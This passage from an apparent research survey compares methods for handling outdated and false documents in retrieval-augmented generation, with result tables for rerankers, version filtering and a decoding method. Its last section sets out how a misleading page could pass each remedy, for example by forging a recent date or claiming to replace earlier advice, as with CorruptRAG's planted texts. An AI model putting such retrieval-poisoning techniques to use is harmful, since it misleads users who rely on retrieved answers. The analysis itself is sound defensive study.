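Sorting questions into types is also hard. The researchers trained a model to do it and tested it on 36 difficult questions, such as timeless ones that mention a year. The first version made both of its decisions correctly on only 12, and a retrained version did so on 29. Neither the retrained model nor a larger one led to more correct answers than hand-written rules did on the three test sets.

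*Re3* (2025) presents a retriever that learns how much weight to give dates for each query. It did best on queries that required both a good text match and the right date, ranking a correct passage first for 74.2% of them and in the top five for 97.1%. On queries where only recency mattered, TempRALM had the better average ranking. A fixed preference for new passages can therefore work better when every query needs recent passages, but a learned weight is more useful when only some do.

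### Reranking by year and choosing a version

Ahmed and colleagues' reranker, in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, takes the four passages that best match the question and gives each one this score:

**score = 0.5 × text similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains update wording**

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. If the collection covers 2004 to 2024, a 2019 guideline has a recency of 0.75 and a 2024 guideline has a recency of 1. The newer guideline gets 0.125 more points for recency, so the older one ranks higher only if its text similarity is more than 0.25 higher.

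The researchers searched a collection with one current and two outdated documents per question, then measured how often the reader model answered wrongly with and without the reranker.

| Subject and model | Correct dates: without reranker | Correct dates: with reranker | No dates: without reranker | No dates: with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
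| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With correct dates, three of the four improvements were statistically significant, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, none of the changes was significant. When the researchers supplied incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document, which was worse than using no reranker.

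A system can find the versions of a page and keep only the latest one written on or before the question date, instead of adding points for newness. Oh and colleagues tested this filtering on questions about the earlier of two dates, for which the older Wikipedia revision is the right one. Without it, the models saw both revisions, with their true revision dates and no collection dates.

| Model | Both revisions | Only the latest revision available by the question date | Gain in points |
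|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 68.6% | 30.9 |
| Phi-4 | 33.6% | 56.6% | 23.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55.6% | 70.6% | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51.5% | 71.8% | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.9% | 68.9% | 15.0 |

A system that favoured the newest revision would have chosen the wrong one every time. The selection rule also works for questions about the present, where it keeps the newest revision. Oh and colleagues mention two existing systems, VersionRAG and ContextNest, that track versions before any text reaches the reader model.

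The rule works only if the system has the question date and can identify two texts as versions of the same page, and ordinary web search often can't meet these requirements. The rule can also discard a useful correction. If a 2025 revision fixes a mistake about who held an office in 2023, a system answering a question about 2023 would keep the uncorrected text.

A less drastic option is to keep old versions and label them. *TEM* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that retrieves facts without penalising older ones, puts them in order and marks replaced versions as "historical", so the reader model can answer questions about the past or the present. But old values can still mislead a model even when the prompt labels them as old. In a separate experiment in *When Old Facts Return*, a model answered 95.4% of questions about current values correctly when the prompt gave only those values.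 When the prompt also gave the earlier value, in the form "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6%. Keeping old values out of the prompt is therefore safer for questions about the present, provided the system can recognise such questions.

### Outdated passages and false ones

A correct date can reveal that a passage is outdated, but not that it is false. Many tests of dates include only outdated passages.

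In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how far a supermarket has cut its food waste. Each question comes with one correct document and a mixture of outdated, false and unhelpful ones. The outdated documents are six months to three years old but are written as if they were current. The false ones contain natural expressions of doubt, such as "pretty sure" or "preliminary findings". The researchers left the date fields out of the prompt, although a document's text may mention dates.

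Their method tries to choose between the documents without using dates:

1. The system asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes" is the document's first confidence score.
2. As the model writes the answer, the system checks how strongly each document on its own points to one next word. This is the second score.
3. The system adds the two scores and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals.
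4. It raises the chance of words that the highest-scoring document favours and lowers the chance of words that the lowest-scoring one favours. The adjustment is larger when the two totals are further apart.

The model's score for each possible next word is **z = z_all + ε(z_high − z_low)**. Here z_all comes from all the documents together, z_high and z_low come from the two selected documents, and ε is the gap between their totals, capped at 1.

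| Model | Five documents: ordinary reading | Five documents: new method | Ten documents: ordinary reading | Ten documents: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11.4% | 16.7% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17.8% | 21.5% | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3-medium 14B | 15.0% | 20.3% | 10.9% | 12.3% |

The method helped every model, but about four in five answers or more were still wrong. This is unsurprising, because an outdated document that reads as current has enough information to answer the question and points clearly to one answer, so it can score as highly as the correct document. The gains could come mainly from suppressing unhelpful documents or from suppressing false ones that express doubt, and we can't tell which from the overall scores.

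A date rule would complement this method well. The correct documents in the benchmark are at most three months old, so the rule could filter out every outdated document. It might not remove false documents, because they could have recent dates.

### Which remedies fail if a date is forged

The remedies rely on different evidence, so a misleading page needs different things to get past them.

| Remedy | What it relies on | What would let a misleading page through |
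|---|---|---|
| Age penalty in search | The page's stated date | A recent date |
| *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval* | The stated date and dates in the text | A recent date for a current question, or a date near the one asked about |
| Ahmed and colleagues' reranker | The stated year and update wording | A recent year, and a claim to replace older guidance |
| Date filter for German statutes | An archive of past versions | A false entry in the archive |
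| Oh and colleagues' version selection | One page's revision history | An edit to that page before the question date |
| Rule against restoring old values | A record of replaced values | A false value that is not in the record |
| Li and colleagues' decoding method | The text of each document | A clear and confident false answer |

The first three remedies fail most directly, because whoever publishes a page usually controls its stated date. Of these studies, only Ahmed and colleagues measured such a failure directly, by testing with incorrect dates. Their reranker has a second weakness, which is that it gives a text a bonus of 0.1 for containing update wording. The bonus has the same effect as 0.2 in text similarity, and anyone can get it by writing that a page replaces earlier advice. CorruptRAG's planted texts, which describe the true answer as outdated, might get it too.

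Selecting from a revision history is safer if a trusted system records the dates, as Wikipedia does, although an outsider could still edit the page. A closed archive is safer still because outsiders can't add to it. According to *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, governments including those of Switzerland, Belgium and Luxembourg publish their laws with explicit validity dates, much as France does. A system that uses such an archive doesn't have to guess from a publication date whether a rule still applies. Most other facts on the web, such as who the mayor of a town is, may have no comparable archive.
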